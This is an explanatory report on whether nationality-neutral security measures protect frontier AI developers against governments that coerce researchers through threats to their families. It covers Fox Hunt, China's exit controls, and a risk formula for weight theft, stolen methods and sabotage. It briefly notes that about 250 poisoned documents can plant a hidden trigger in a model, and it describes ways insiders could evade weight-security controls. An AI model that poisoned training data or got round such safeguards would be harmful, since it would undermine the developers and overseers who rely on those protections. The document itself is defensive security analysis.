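# Whether nationality-neutral measures are enough against state coercion of AI researchers

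## How a state can coerce a researcher, and what it could gain

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their researchers come from many countries, and some have parents, siblings or property in a state whose government wants the company's technology. State coercion of an AI researcher is a government's use of threats against the researcher, or against people close to them, to obtain the company's secrets or interfere with its work. It is a kind of insider threat (the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it) in which the insider is also a victim.

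### Coercion and its neighbours

Coercion means making a person act by threatening harm to them or to people they care about. An intelligence service has other ways to get an insider's help. It can pay, as in the case of a man named Chen, who pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of China and to conspiring to bribe a public official (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). It can appeal to patriotism, as when a consular officer tells an engineer that her country needs her expertise. It can also deceive people about whom they are working for. According to News 12's *Ex-NYPD sergeant gets 18 months for stalking NJ resident* (2025), the private investigator Michael McMahon said this happened to him when he worked on a Chinese operation in New Jersey, but a jury convicted him. Some insiders steal for themselves, with no state involved at the start, as when an engineer copies source code to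 found a company.

Real operations mix these methods, but the distinction matters because an employer who looks for debts, greed or divided loyalties may find none of them in a coerced employee. That employee may like the job, believe in the company and want most of all to escape the coercion safely.

### What governments have done to people abroad

Coercion of this sort is a form of transnational repression, in which a state tries to intimidate or control people abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, sorts the methods into four groups: direct attacks, such as assault or abduction; the use of another country's institutions to have someone detained or deported, for instance through an Interpol notice; controls on movement, such as revoking a passport or refusing consular services; and threats from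 a distance. The last group includes "coercion by proxy", in which officials threaten relatives or associates who remain in the country of origin. This is probably the most worrying form for a researcher in California, because it requires no agents on American soil.

The fullest count comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political rights. Its report *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026) recorded 126 incidents in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375, and found that at least 54 governments had tried to silence dissidents abroad. China accounts for 319 of the 1,375 incidents, Turkey for 160 and Russia for 100. The database covers only physical, direct acts. Of the 126 incidents in 2025, 97 were detentions or unlawful deportations and ten took place in the Americas. The targets the report describes are mostly activists, opposition politicians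 and members of minorities. The count shows that many governments will act against people beyond their borders, but Freedom House does not tally long-distance threats case by case, so the count gives no rate for quiet threats against a person's family.

Pressure on relatives is better documented in Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign that China's Ministry of Public Security directs to make people return to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Multi-Year 'Operation Fox Hunt' Repatriation Campaign* calls it an "extralegal repatriation effort". Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in July 2020 that hundreds of its targets lived in the United States and that many were American citizens or green card holders (Taipei Times, 2020). When the Chinese government could not locate one target, he said, it sent an emissary to tell the target's family in the United States that the target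 could return promptly or commit suicide. According to the Washington Examiner's *FBI Director Christopher Wray says China's 'Fox Hunt' targets and threatens Chinese Americans*, Wray also said that when targets refused to return, their relatives in both countries had faced threats, and police in China had arrested some relatives "for leverage".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Three Defendants of Interstate Stalking of Chinese Nationals* reports that a Brooklyn jury convicted McMahon and two others in June 2023, the first convictions at a US trial connected with Fox Hunt. McMahon received 18 months in prison. Another defendant, Quanzhong An, received 20 months for his part in a scheme to force a US resident home, in which he repeatedly harassed the man and his family. These efforts all aimed to make people return, and Wray said the campaign's ultimate goal was to suppress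 dissent. The campaign is evidence that China has a method of coercion and is willing to use it in the United States, but not that China has used it to extract trade secrets.

### How an attempt would run

Nobody has published a full account of a state operation to coerce an employee of an AI developer, so the likely course of one has to be inferred from what states have done in other settings and, for the middle steps, from what a patient intelligence service would need.

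The service starts by finding a target. Research papers carry their authors' names, and professional profiles often give the employer and the team. Stolen data can add more. Andrew Lohn, who leads a group on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, discussed such data in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), his April 2026 testimony before a congressional commission on China. He recalled the thefts of US government personnel records and of Equifax credit data on about half of all Americans. He also said that people have begun to keep verbatim archives of their conversations with AI systems, in formats that are easy to steal and could be used for coercion.

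The state then needs a pressure point, something the researcher values and the state can reach, and relatives are the obvious one. Officials can question a parent, prosecute a brother or stop a sister from leaving the country. They can also freeze savings, seize a flat or refuse to renew the passport on which the researcher's visa, and so the job, depends. They can deny passports to relatives at home as well. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that China often denies passports to people from areas it considers high-risk who cannot provide the extra paperwork it demands. If the researcher travels home, the state can restrict their own liberty too. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2025) noted two exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, that came to light in July 2025. One was on a US government employee who was in China on a personal visit, and the other was on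 an Atlanta-based employee of the bank Wells Fargo who was there on business.

A state can use passport renewal as leverage only over its own citizens. The other levers do not depend on the researcher's citizenship. Someone who became an American years ago may still have a father in Wuhan whom the Chinese government could pressure.

The first request is probably small, such as the name of a team leader, an organisation chart or an opinion on a published paper. A researcher can easily comply and excuse doing so, and the service can later threaten to reveal each lapse. Fox Hunt was not always so gradual, as the message about suicide shows, but its aim was a single act from each target. A service that wants months of access from someone who must keep behaving normally at work has good reason to go slowly.

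The requests then move towards what the company guards. The researcher still fears for the family, and now also fears being fired or prosecuted in the United States for what they have already given the service. The arrangement depends on secrecy, so the handler warns that telling the employer or the police will bring harm to the family at home. The researcher cannot find out whether this is a bluff.

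### China's controls on leaving the country

Exit control is the form of pressure with the most new evidence from 2026, and that evidence directly concerns AI specialists. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before travelling abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers ask top researchers to hand over their passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, with little practical difference between the two. It also relays a Wall Street Journal report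 that Chinese authorities had warned AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, partly because they feared Americans might detain executives as diplomatic leverage.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the controls had widened to families. Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must now get Beijing's approval even for short trips, according to the story as carried by The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, again unnamed, did not know whether the rule covers the families of everyone already restricted, but they said that Beijing plans to add people to the list over time.

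A separate decree on exit and entry took effect on 15 September 2026, and its text is public. Article 4, in Sinocism's English version, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), covers, among others, Chinese citizens who engage abroad in "unlawful or criminal activities" that endanger national security and interests. Authorities may bar them from leaving China for six months to three years from the day they return. The article also allows an exit ban, with no stated maximum term, on citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. Under Article 6, authorities need not notify the person if notice could affect national security, so some people may first learn of a ban at the airport.

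CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a Japanese briefing on trade security, cites press reports that in March 2026, before the decree, China barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI company that Meta was acquiring, from leaving the country. CISTEC reads the decree as providing a clear legal basis for such bans. But *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, finds no new general requirement for exit approval in the decree, and CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* notes that Chinese people are generally free to travel.

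All these rules bind people in China. The travel approvals apply to staff of Chinese companies and some of their relatives, and their reported purpose is to keep know-how from leaving the country. They give Beijing no direct power over an employee in San Francisco. The decree can penalise conduct abroad, but it takes effect only after the person has returned. Beijing's leverage over researchers overseas is an inference from these rules. A government that can stop a wife at the border because of her husband's work in Hangzhou could also stop a mother because of her son's work in California. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China's exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) gives this inference some support, since it describes exit bans on activists and members of their families. No such ban on the family of a researcher at a foreign AI developer seems to have become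 public.

### What a researcher could yield

Lohn names three things besides chips that China may want to steal from American AI companies: model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, and the tacit knowledge that goes into training. A coerced insider could also inform on colleagues or damage the company's work. Access controls, which limit what an employee can reach, copy or change, protect some of these things much better than others.

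| What the researcher could provide | Its use to a state | What an access control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Whoever copies them can run the model | A great deal: the company can isolate the files and require two people to approve any access |
| Source code | Saves a rival months of engineering | Something: each engineer can see only part of the code, but must be able to read that part |
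| Methods carried in memory | Help a rival train its own models and avoid failed experiments | Little after the fact: it can limit who learns a method, and cannot make anyone forget it |
| Information about colleagues | Points to the next target and the next pressure point | Very little, since ordinary office life supplies most of it |
| Sabotage of code, training data or safety tests | Delays the company or plants a hidden flaw | A good deal against open changes, through review by a second person; less against a subtle one |

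The row on memory is the most awkward. Lohn compares the problem with the machines that print advanced chips using extreme ultraviolet light, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of experience, held in engineers' heads, to keep running. As companies write down their working knowledge in forms that AI agents can use, he expects more of it to become available to digital thieves. Writing it down would also let access controls cover more of it, though researchers would keep what they have already learned.

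Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. To sabotage a model this way, an insider who can add to its training data would not need to add much.

### What is known about AI laboratories, and two answers

Almost nothing is publicly known about coercion of staff at frontier AI developers. Lohn told the commission that the Chinese Communist Party had "tempted or coerced AI researchers to China", but his only source for the coercion is Wray's press conference on Fox Hunt. His statement is also about drawing researchers to China rather than making them spy where they are. In the public record, no prosecutor or company has described a case in which a state threatened a researcher's relatives to obtain a frontier developer's secrets. It is impossible to tell from that record whether such cases are rare or hidden, since coercion that depends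 on the victim's silence leaves few traces when it works.

There are two main views of what precautions companies and governments should take. One is that nationality-neutral measures are enough. These are security measures that don't refer to citizenship, nationality or country of birth, such as help for employees whose families are threatened, ways to report an approach without fear of losing one's job, and access controls that apply to everyone. The other view accepts most of those measures but holds that they leave too much risk against the strongest states, so some nationality-based restrictions, which limit hiring, role or access because of a person's citizenship or nationality, remain necessary. Its defenders stress the power these states have over people within their borders, usually citing China's National Intelligence Law. The two sides can agree on nearly everything about how coercion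 works and still disagree about how much danger remains once the neutral measures are in place, and whether nationality-based restrictions would reduce it enough to justify their drawbacks.

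## What "nationality-neutral" and "enough" mean

People who argue over whether nationality-neutral measures are enough often mean different things by "nationality-neutral" and "enough". A rule can be neutral in its wording but not in its effects, and "enough" can mean anything from keeping researchers perfectly safe to being a sensible use of money.

### Five kinds of rule

Security rules for staff differ in how much weight they give to citizenship. Some give it none and apply the same controls to everyone. For example, a company might require two people to approve any copy of its model weights, whether the request comes from a founder from Ohio or a new hire from Shanghai. Logging can also apply to all staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on how American AI laboratories could screen staff, recommends logging what people type into internal models and what the models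 produce. A record of opened files would miss controlled information that a model generates on request.

In exposure-based screening, the employer assesses what a foreign state could use against each person, such as close relatives, property, travel or official contacts. The best-known American model is Guideline B, on foreign influence, in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which federal agencies use to decide who may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. Under Guideline B, contact with a foreign relative raises a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or coercion. The adjudicator also considers the country where the relative lives, including whether it has a record of targeting Americans for secrets. Under US arms-export rules, employers apply a similar test for some transfers, screening for "substantive contacts"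 such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there. Another example is NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum on research security. According to Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, it was meant to deal with people who, at a state's prompting, conceal ties to an adversary's military.

Where nationality is one factor among several, the employer asks all these questions and also treats citizenship of a particular state as a reason for caution, which other facts can outweigh. A Chinese citizen with no relatives in China might pass, but their citizenship would count against them in a way a Canadian's wouldn't. Nationality can also affect who is examined. Just Security's proposal would base most decisions on contacts and conduct, and reserve the closest scrutiny for the few people who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. But it concerns "foreign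 persons", which in US export law means people who are not citizens, permanent residents or otherwise protected, such as refugees, so citizenship largely decides who is asked about their exposure.

A licence rule goes further, because the employer needs the government's permission before certain nationals can do certain work. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. The employer submits a separate application and résumé for each person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Nationals of partner countries can sometimes use exceptions that Chinese nationals can't.

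A categorical bar applies regardless of individual circumstances. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked for something close to this at the Energy Department's laboratories. Their letter urged the department to expel thousands of Chinese nationals or resident aliens who work in or visit its facilities (Washington Times, 2026).

A licence requirement can become a ban without any change in its wording if the government refuses the licences. Under the arms-export rules, the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to release its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described this as a direction to deny all foreign nationals access. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it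 withdrew both models worldwide, and its own foreign-person employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anyone who proposes a licence requirement as a moderate option therefore needs to say how often and how quickly the government would grant licences.

### Where neutrality ends

Controls that apply equally to everyone are clearly neutral, and rules that weigh, license or bar by nationality clearly aren't. Exposure-based screening is borderline, and whether it is neutral depends largely on the drafting. An older version of the foreign-influence guideline, which appears on the U.S. Army's *Foreign Influence* page, treats it as a possible security risk when close relatives "are not citizens of the United States" or may be subject to duress. Under that wording, a mother's foreign passport was enough to raise the concern. The 2017 wording also requires a heightened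 risk, and some adjudicators have taken this requirement seriously. A case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over security clearances, includes a passage from an Energy Department opinion that could not find that foreign relatives, a job in a foreign-owned restaurant or foreign travel were sufficient in themselves to raise a concern.

Even the 2017 wording mentions relatives' citizenship, though not the applicant's. A company that wants a strictly neutral rule can instead ask where relatives live. This is also the better question, because a government can reach a mother in its own capital much more easily than one in Toronto. Passports are harder to handle. They are a source of leverage, but an employer who asks about them learns the researcher's citizenship, and a screen that counts citizenship is no longer neutral.

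A screen with neutral wording can still flag mostly one group. Suppose a hypothetical company has 200 researchers, 50 of them nationals of the coercing state, and that 40 of those 50 have a parent or sibling there, compared with 15 of the other 150. Screening only for relatives there would flag 80% of the nationals and 10% of everyone else. A critic can fairly say that this works as a nationality rule. There seems to be little good evidence on how large the difference is in practice. The National Security Law Firm, which represents clearance applicants, lists immigrants, first-generation Americans and people with foreign spouses among those who worry about Guideline B, but this is marketing and gives no failure rates.

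The defence is that the screen and a nationality bar would pick out different people. In the example, the screen doesn't flag ten nationals whom a bar would exclude, and it flags 15 other people whom a bar would miss. A flagged person can also still get access. The Department of Defense (2017) raised concerns about one applicant's ties to Afghanistan, but the judge granted access to sensitive information. Coacher (2022), an administrative judge, denied a clearance to another applicant, who had failed to answer the foreign-influence concern. Exposure-based screening is therefore neutral in wording but unequal in effect, and how much that matters depends largely on what follows a flag. An employer who responds with a security contact and help for the family burdens the person much less than one who takes them off the project.

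Public arguments often blur the line. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was among the department's concerns about the company, according to a Washington Post passage in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). "Ties" could mean a passport, a birthplace, a relative or a contract with a ministry, and each would call for a different rule. The case is also a poor guide to how strong such concerns are, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the record the government filed to justify its measures against Anthropic as "slim".

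### Hard cases

The differences between the rules are easiest to see with people whose citizenship and exposure don't match. The table assumes that the researcher works in the United States and that the bar covers citizens of the coercing state.

| Researcher | Likely leverage | Exposure-based screening | Licence for foreign persons | Bar on the state's citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised American whose parents live under the coercing state | Parents | Flags | Does not apply | Does not apply if the old citizenship has ended |
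| National of that state with no ties left | Passport | Probably clears | Applies | Excludes |
| Permanent resident who is still that state's citizen | Passport, and any relatives there | Depends on the ties | Does not apply | Excludes |
| Dual citizen of that state and the US | Passport, and any relatives there | Depends on the ties | Does not apply | Excludes, unless the rule exempts Americans |
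| Native-born American whose spouse's family lives there | Parents-in-law | Flags | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Naturalised citizens are the most awkward case for rules based on nationality, because a new passport does not protect their parents. Clearance judges do consider such relatives. The law firm Tully Legal describes an applicant whose mother and three sisters lived in Iraq, where the judge found a heightened risk that relatives and associates might be vulnerable to pressure or coercion. The firm's *Understanding Guideline B Foreign Influence* also discusses an American citizen, born in Hong Kong, with contacts in China. Guideline B allows "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties in the United States" to count in an applicant's favour. Those ties help to settle doubts about allegiance, but they are less reassuring about coercion, since a completely loyal person may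 still give in to protect their mother.

A bar on the state's citizens errs in the opposite direction when it excludes a national with no ties left, over whom the state has little hold except a passport. That hold would weaken if the researcher became a permanent resident, because the right to work in the United States would no longer depend on the foreign passport, but the bar would still apply.

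Whom a nationality rule covers also depends on how it treats permanent residents. US export law doesn't count them as foreign persons, although their relatives may be just as exposed to coercion as those of a colleague on a work visa. The senators' letter included resident aliens. A rule for the laboratories based on the letter would cover many people whom a rule based on export law would leave out, so "some nationality restrictions" is not yet a definite proposal.

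Similarly, a bar on "foreigners" would admit a researcher with dual citizenship in the United States and the coercing state, while a bar on "citizens of the coercing state" would exclude them, even though the state's leverage over them is the same under either rule. If the researcher visits that state, it may well treat them as its own citizen and ignore their American passport.

Nationality rules don't cover native-born Americans. Guideline B can, because it considers people who share the applicant's home "regardless of citizenship status", as well as foreign relatives. Rules that name one country also don't cover people from any other country. A bar on Chinese citizens, for example, would not have applied to the OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026 on a charge of bugging a conference room. He is a Saudi national, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI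 employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The charge does not involve coercion.

### Three senses of "enough"

On the strictest reading, measures are enough only if no attempt at coercion succeeds. Nothing meets this standard, including a nationality bar, since a state can also threaten the families of people the bar doesn't exclude. Anyone who rejects neutral measures because they are imperfect would also have to reject nationality rules.

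A more usable reading is that the measures are enough if the residual risk, the chance of loss that remains once they are in place, falls below a stated tolerance, such as one success in 50 years. Another reading is that they are enough if the drawbacks of adding a nationality rule would outweigh the reduction in risk. The two tests can give different answers. A company may be in serious danger but have no reason to adopt a nationality rule, because the rule would hardly help. A nationality rule with few drawbacks may also be worthwhile for a company that is already within its tolerance.

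The federal guidelines partly reflect two of these standards. Adjudicators must decide whether a person is "an acceptable security risk", which implies that some risk is tolerable. They must also resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which is closer to demanding no failures at all.

In the debate about AI laboratories, people switch between the standards more freely. The senators warned that the presence of Chinese nationals increases the risk of theft. Almost any group of employees could increase that risk, and the increase justifies expulsion only if it is large enough to outweigh the loss of the group's work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that laboratory security falls far short of what is needed to counter top-priority attacks by nation-states. It points to the large share of Chinese nationals among frontier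 researchers and to Beijing's use of family and financial ties. This is an argument that the present risk exceeds any reasonable tolerance, but it doesn't establish which measures would reduce that risk.

Just Security uses the tolerance standard when it recommends access tiers and logging to "manage any residual risk", though it gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. It also considers the downsides of security measures when it asks for the burden on each employee to match the risk, as did Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team when she called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". The investor Shaun Maguire, who wants the industry to focus on hiring US citizens, complained of Silicon Valley's "maximum naivete" towards foreign spies. Mulligan and Maguire could both be right, since a company can have very valuable foreign researchers and poor security.

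### A formula for the risk

A rough calculation makes the disagreement easier to locate. The expected number of successful coercions in a year is:

Expected successes per year = the sum, over all staff, of P(approached) × P(yields if approached) × P(succeeds if yielding)

Measures differ in which of the three probabilities they affect. Help for threatened families and safe ways to report an approach make people less likely to yield. Access controls make a person who has yielded less likely to succeed, while exclusion removes people from the sum.

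The company with 200 researchers can serve as an example again. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has published real rates for AI developers. Suppose that in a year the state approaches 4% of its 50 nationals at the company, or two people, and 25% of those approached yield. It also approaches 1% of the other 150 researchers, or 1.5 people on average, and 10% of those approached yield. Each person who yields has a 50% chance of getting the state what it wants.

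| Policy | Expected successes per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| No new measures | (2 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.325 | 3 years |
| Exclude the 50 nationals; the state gives up those approaches | 1.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 13 years |
| Exclude the 50 nationals; the state redirects both approaches | 3.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.175 | 6 years |
| Keep everyone; controls cut success to 0.05 | 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.0325 | 31 years |
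| Both measures; the state redirects both approaches | 3.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0175 | 57 years |
| Both measures; the state gives up those approaches | 1.5 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0075 | 133 years |

On these inputs, the controls do much better than exclusion. If the company replaces the 50 with people who face the same risk as the other 150, exclusion on its own looks slightly worse, at 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0.075 or 0.175.

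The gap between 0.075 and 0.175 is the effect of substitution, a state's shift to other people or methods when one route is closed. An intelligence service wants the secret and will take it from anyone who has it. Substitution may well have a larger effect than the table suggests, because the 10% yield rate is an average and a competent service would pick the people it can press hardest. In the earlier example, 15 of the 150 have a parent or sibling in the coercing state. If the service directs both approaches at them and they yield as often as the excluded nationals did, the total returns to 0.325, its level before exclusion. Many of these people could be naturalised citizens, whom most nationality rules don't cover.

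A state can also obtain a company's technology without an insider. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed cyber intrusions and insider threats among the weaknesses of American AI companies. A state can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic says, according to Just Security, that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The formula counts only coerced staff, so it leaves out both cyber intrusions and distillation. A measure that halves the coercion figure may therefore reduce the company's total losses by much less than half, whether the measure is a neutral control on staff or exclusion.

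### When the ranking changes

The result depends most on how well the controls work. With everyone still employed, the total is 0.65 multiplied by the success rate of the state's approaches. If the state redirects its approaches, controls do better than exclusion when they bring that rate below about 0.27. If it doesn't, they have to bring it below about 0.12. At a rate of 0.2 the total is 0.13, and controls do better only if the state redirects. At 0.3 the total is 0.195, and exclusion does better either way.

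It is doubtful that a company could reach 0.05 soon, or for everything it wants to protect. War on the Rocks (2025), an online magazine about defence, argues that safeguards that can withstand a determined state take years to build, while AI models advance in months. If the controls took three years to build and gave no protection until then, the company would expect a state to succeed about once in that time. With exclusion, it would expect between 0.2 and 0.5 successes over the same three years.

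The other reason is that access controls do little to protect methods that researchers carry in memory. If controls reduced success only to 0.4 for such methods, the total would be 0.26, and exclusion would do better. The ranking can therefore differ between secrets within one company, so a conclusion about weights may not hold for know-how.

The comparison also depends on the gap in yield rates. If nationals of the coercing state were no more likely to yield than anyone else, at 10%, and the state redirected every approach, exclusion would have no effect, because the same number of approaches would succeed at the same rate. If 70% of the nationals yielded, exclusion would narrowly beat even very good controls, at 0.075 against 0.0775, but only if the state gave up the blocked approaches. A more aggressive state, one that approached 12% of the nationals each year, would have a similar effect.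 The controls would then leave 0.0825, slightly worse than exclusion if the state gave up the blocked approaches, but exclusion would leave 0.375 if the state redirected all six.

Measures that help people resist can also work as well as exclusion. If family support and confidential reporting halved both yield rates and did nothing else, the total would fall from 0.325 to 0.1625, slightly below the total for exclusion with redirected approaches.

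Whether to exclude the 50 as well as having the controls depends on the value of the secret and on what "enough" means. Without the controls, exclusion prevents between 0.15 and 0.25 successes a year. With them, it prevents only 0.015 to 0.025. If one success would cost $1 billion, adding exclusion to good controls is worth $15 million to $25 million a year, or $300,000 to $500,000 for each person excluded. That could easily be less than a leading researcher's contribution. If one success would cost $100 billion, exclusion is worth $30 million to $50 million a person each year, and the case for doing both is much stronger.

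If the tolerance is one success in 20 years, the controls are enough by themselves. If it is one in 50 years, neither measure is enough alone, but the two together are. No row of the table meets a tolerance of zero. Even with both measures in place against a state that never redirects an approach, there is about a 7% chance of at least one success in ten years.

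## The case that neutral measures are enough

In the example of the company with 200 researchers, good access controls reduced the risk from coercion much more than excluding the coercing state's nationals did. People who think neutral measures are enough believe that this result holds generally. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A coerced person can hand over only what they can reach.
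2. Structural controls, such as isolated storage and two-person approval, can make that very little for anyone.
3. Support for threatened employees and safe ways to report an approach make people less likely to give in, and help the company find out sooner.
4. The same controls also stop bribed, ideological and careless insiders of every nationality.
5. A nationality rule therefore adds little.

The argument is strong for model weights and much weaker for methods that researchers remember. It also depends on controls that AI developers have only partly built.

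### What a coerced person can reach

A threat changes what an employee is willing to do, but it doesn't give her access to anything new. If police in China detain an engineer's father, she may agree to cooperate, but the company's systems still block her from files she isn't authorized to open. By restricting access, the company can therefore limit the damage without knowing who is under pressure, which helps because coerced employees have strong reasons to hide it.

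A coerced engineer may be able to reach more than her own access allows, because an intelligence service can give her tools. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that a $180 USB cable can provide full remote control of a device. An engineer with no access to the weights could plug one into the computer of a colleague who has it. The state's hackers could then use that computer to get to whatever they could reach from it. RAND's stricter security levels deal with this by banning unauthorised devices and requiring secure hardware for anyone with access.

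### Protecting the weights

Model weights suit structural controls because the files are large and few people need to copy them. RAND estimated that frontier model weights take up terabytes, and most work with a model doesn't require free access to the whole file. A company can keep the weights in isolated storage and let researchers use them through an interface that runs an experiment and returns only the result. It can log every use, look for unusual patterns, and limit how much data leaves the storage, preferably with hardware so that nobody can lift the limit by changing a setting.

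Suppose a model's weights fill 5 terabytes and the storage system can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying them out would take 500 days, even if a coerced researcher used the entire allowance and nobody noticed.

The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Models that serve customers are the hardest to protect, because their servers need the weights and a connection to the outside world. Even RAND's strictest security level exempts production use from complete isolation, and RAND said companies would need more research and development to run public models securely at that level. A state could direct its insider at those servers. It could also look for a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine, where the controls on the main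 copy would not apply.

### Several insiders, and the people who run the controls

Two-person approval forces the state to find two insiders for the most sensitive operations. The added difficulty depends on how many people can approve them. Suppose the state approaches all of these people and each has an independent 5% chance of yielding.

| Number of approvers | Chance that at least one yields | Chance that at least two yield |
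|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

With 50 approvers, the rule gives little protection against a state that is willing to approach all of them. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless it cuts access to something like the low tens of people. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

A company can make collusion harder by choosing approvers at random. If software picks two approvers from 20 people for a weekly operation, a given pair of colluders will be picked together about once every 190 weeks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the strongest states, includes US government guidance that recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder.

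The table's weak point is that it assumes approvers give in independently of each other. A competent intelligence service would choose the approvers it can press hardest, and two people with parents in the same city might both give in. The company could reduce this risk by not pairing people whose relatives live under the same government. This would require knowing where employees' relatives live, but not the employees' own nationality.

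Someone also has to administer the storage, encryption keys and logs, and a coerced administrator could switch off the limits that apply to everyone else. The usual answer is to separate duties, so that the person who grants access can't approve their own request and the person who runs a system can't edit its logs. RAND's fourth level protects the logs in hardware. Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing cryptographic secrets between people, and require that two authorised people always be present in areas with access to protected information. An administrator then needs an accomplice, like any other insider. Keeping the group of administrators small gives a state fewer people to approach, but a state that learns who they are will have more reason to pressure each of them.

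### Sabotage

Structural controls are less effective against sabotage than against theft, because changing code and data is a researcher's ordinary job. Under the draft standard, systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write code interactively on them. Elsewhere on the protected network, the standard allows experiments with code that hasn't passed full human review, but only in confined environments with limited privileges. Banning such experiments would make automated AI research very slow.

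Training data is even harder to protect. The standard requires companies to isolate and screen outside data, with human review of suspicious material, but acknowledges that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An insider probably has an advantage over an outsider, because colleagues trust the data she prepares.

A defender of neutral measures can reply that review by a second person catches crude sabotage and that records of each change let the company trace and undo the damage. This is a good answer when someone notices the damage, but these measures do little against a hidden trigger that nobody finds. RAND's 2024 study covers the theft of weights but not the poisoning of training data, so it doesn't help on this point.

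### Knowledge in memory

The most serious objection is that researchers can pass on what they know, and a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would not stop a secret that fits in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examined how companies could protect techniques and design know-how, drawing on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts. The experts rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for all five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to pass on. Participants said that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

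The main neutral measure against coercion is compartmentalisation, which divides information so that fewer people know a complete method. If a training method has five essential parts and each researcher knows only one, the state needs five sources. Some know-how is also protected because there is too much of it to memorise. A researcher can describe the idea behind a training pipeline, but can't recite its tens of thousands of lines of code.

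However, compartmentalisation greatly hinders research, because researchers make progress by sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for methods than for weights. The measures at their two highest levels include isolated facilities, restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and vetting to government standards. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

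Secrets also leave when researchers change jobs. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), top researchers keep moving between the leading laboratories, which now resemble a single ecosystem. Each move takes knowledge to a company that may protect it less well.

Another reply is that stolen methods go out of date. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that, for models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a stolen method that halves the required computing power is worth roughly eight months of average progress. The thief also needs the chips and engineers to use it. These points are more reassuring about weak attackers than about China, which has capable AI developers of its own. A major method can also improve every later generation of models, whereas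 stolen weights give the thief only one.

The claim that controls can leave any one person with very little to hand over fails for short, valuable methods that many researchers need to know. Compartmentalisation can reduce the number of people who know these methods, but a company that shared them with almost nobody would have trouble doing research.

### How support changes the decision to yield

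An engineer on a work visa might have a brother in police custody in the state that is coercing her. If she refuses to help that state, her brother may be harmed, and if she tells her employer, she may also lose her job and visa. Giving in can therefore look like the only choice that protects anyone.

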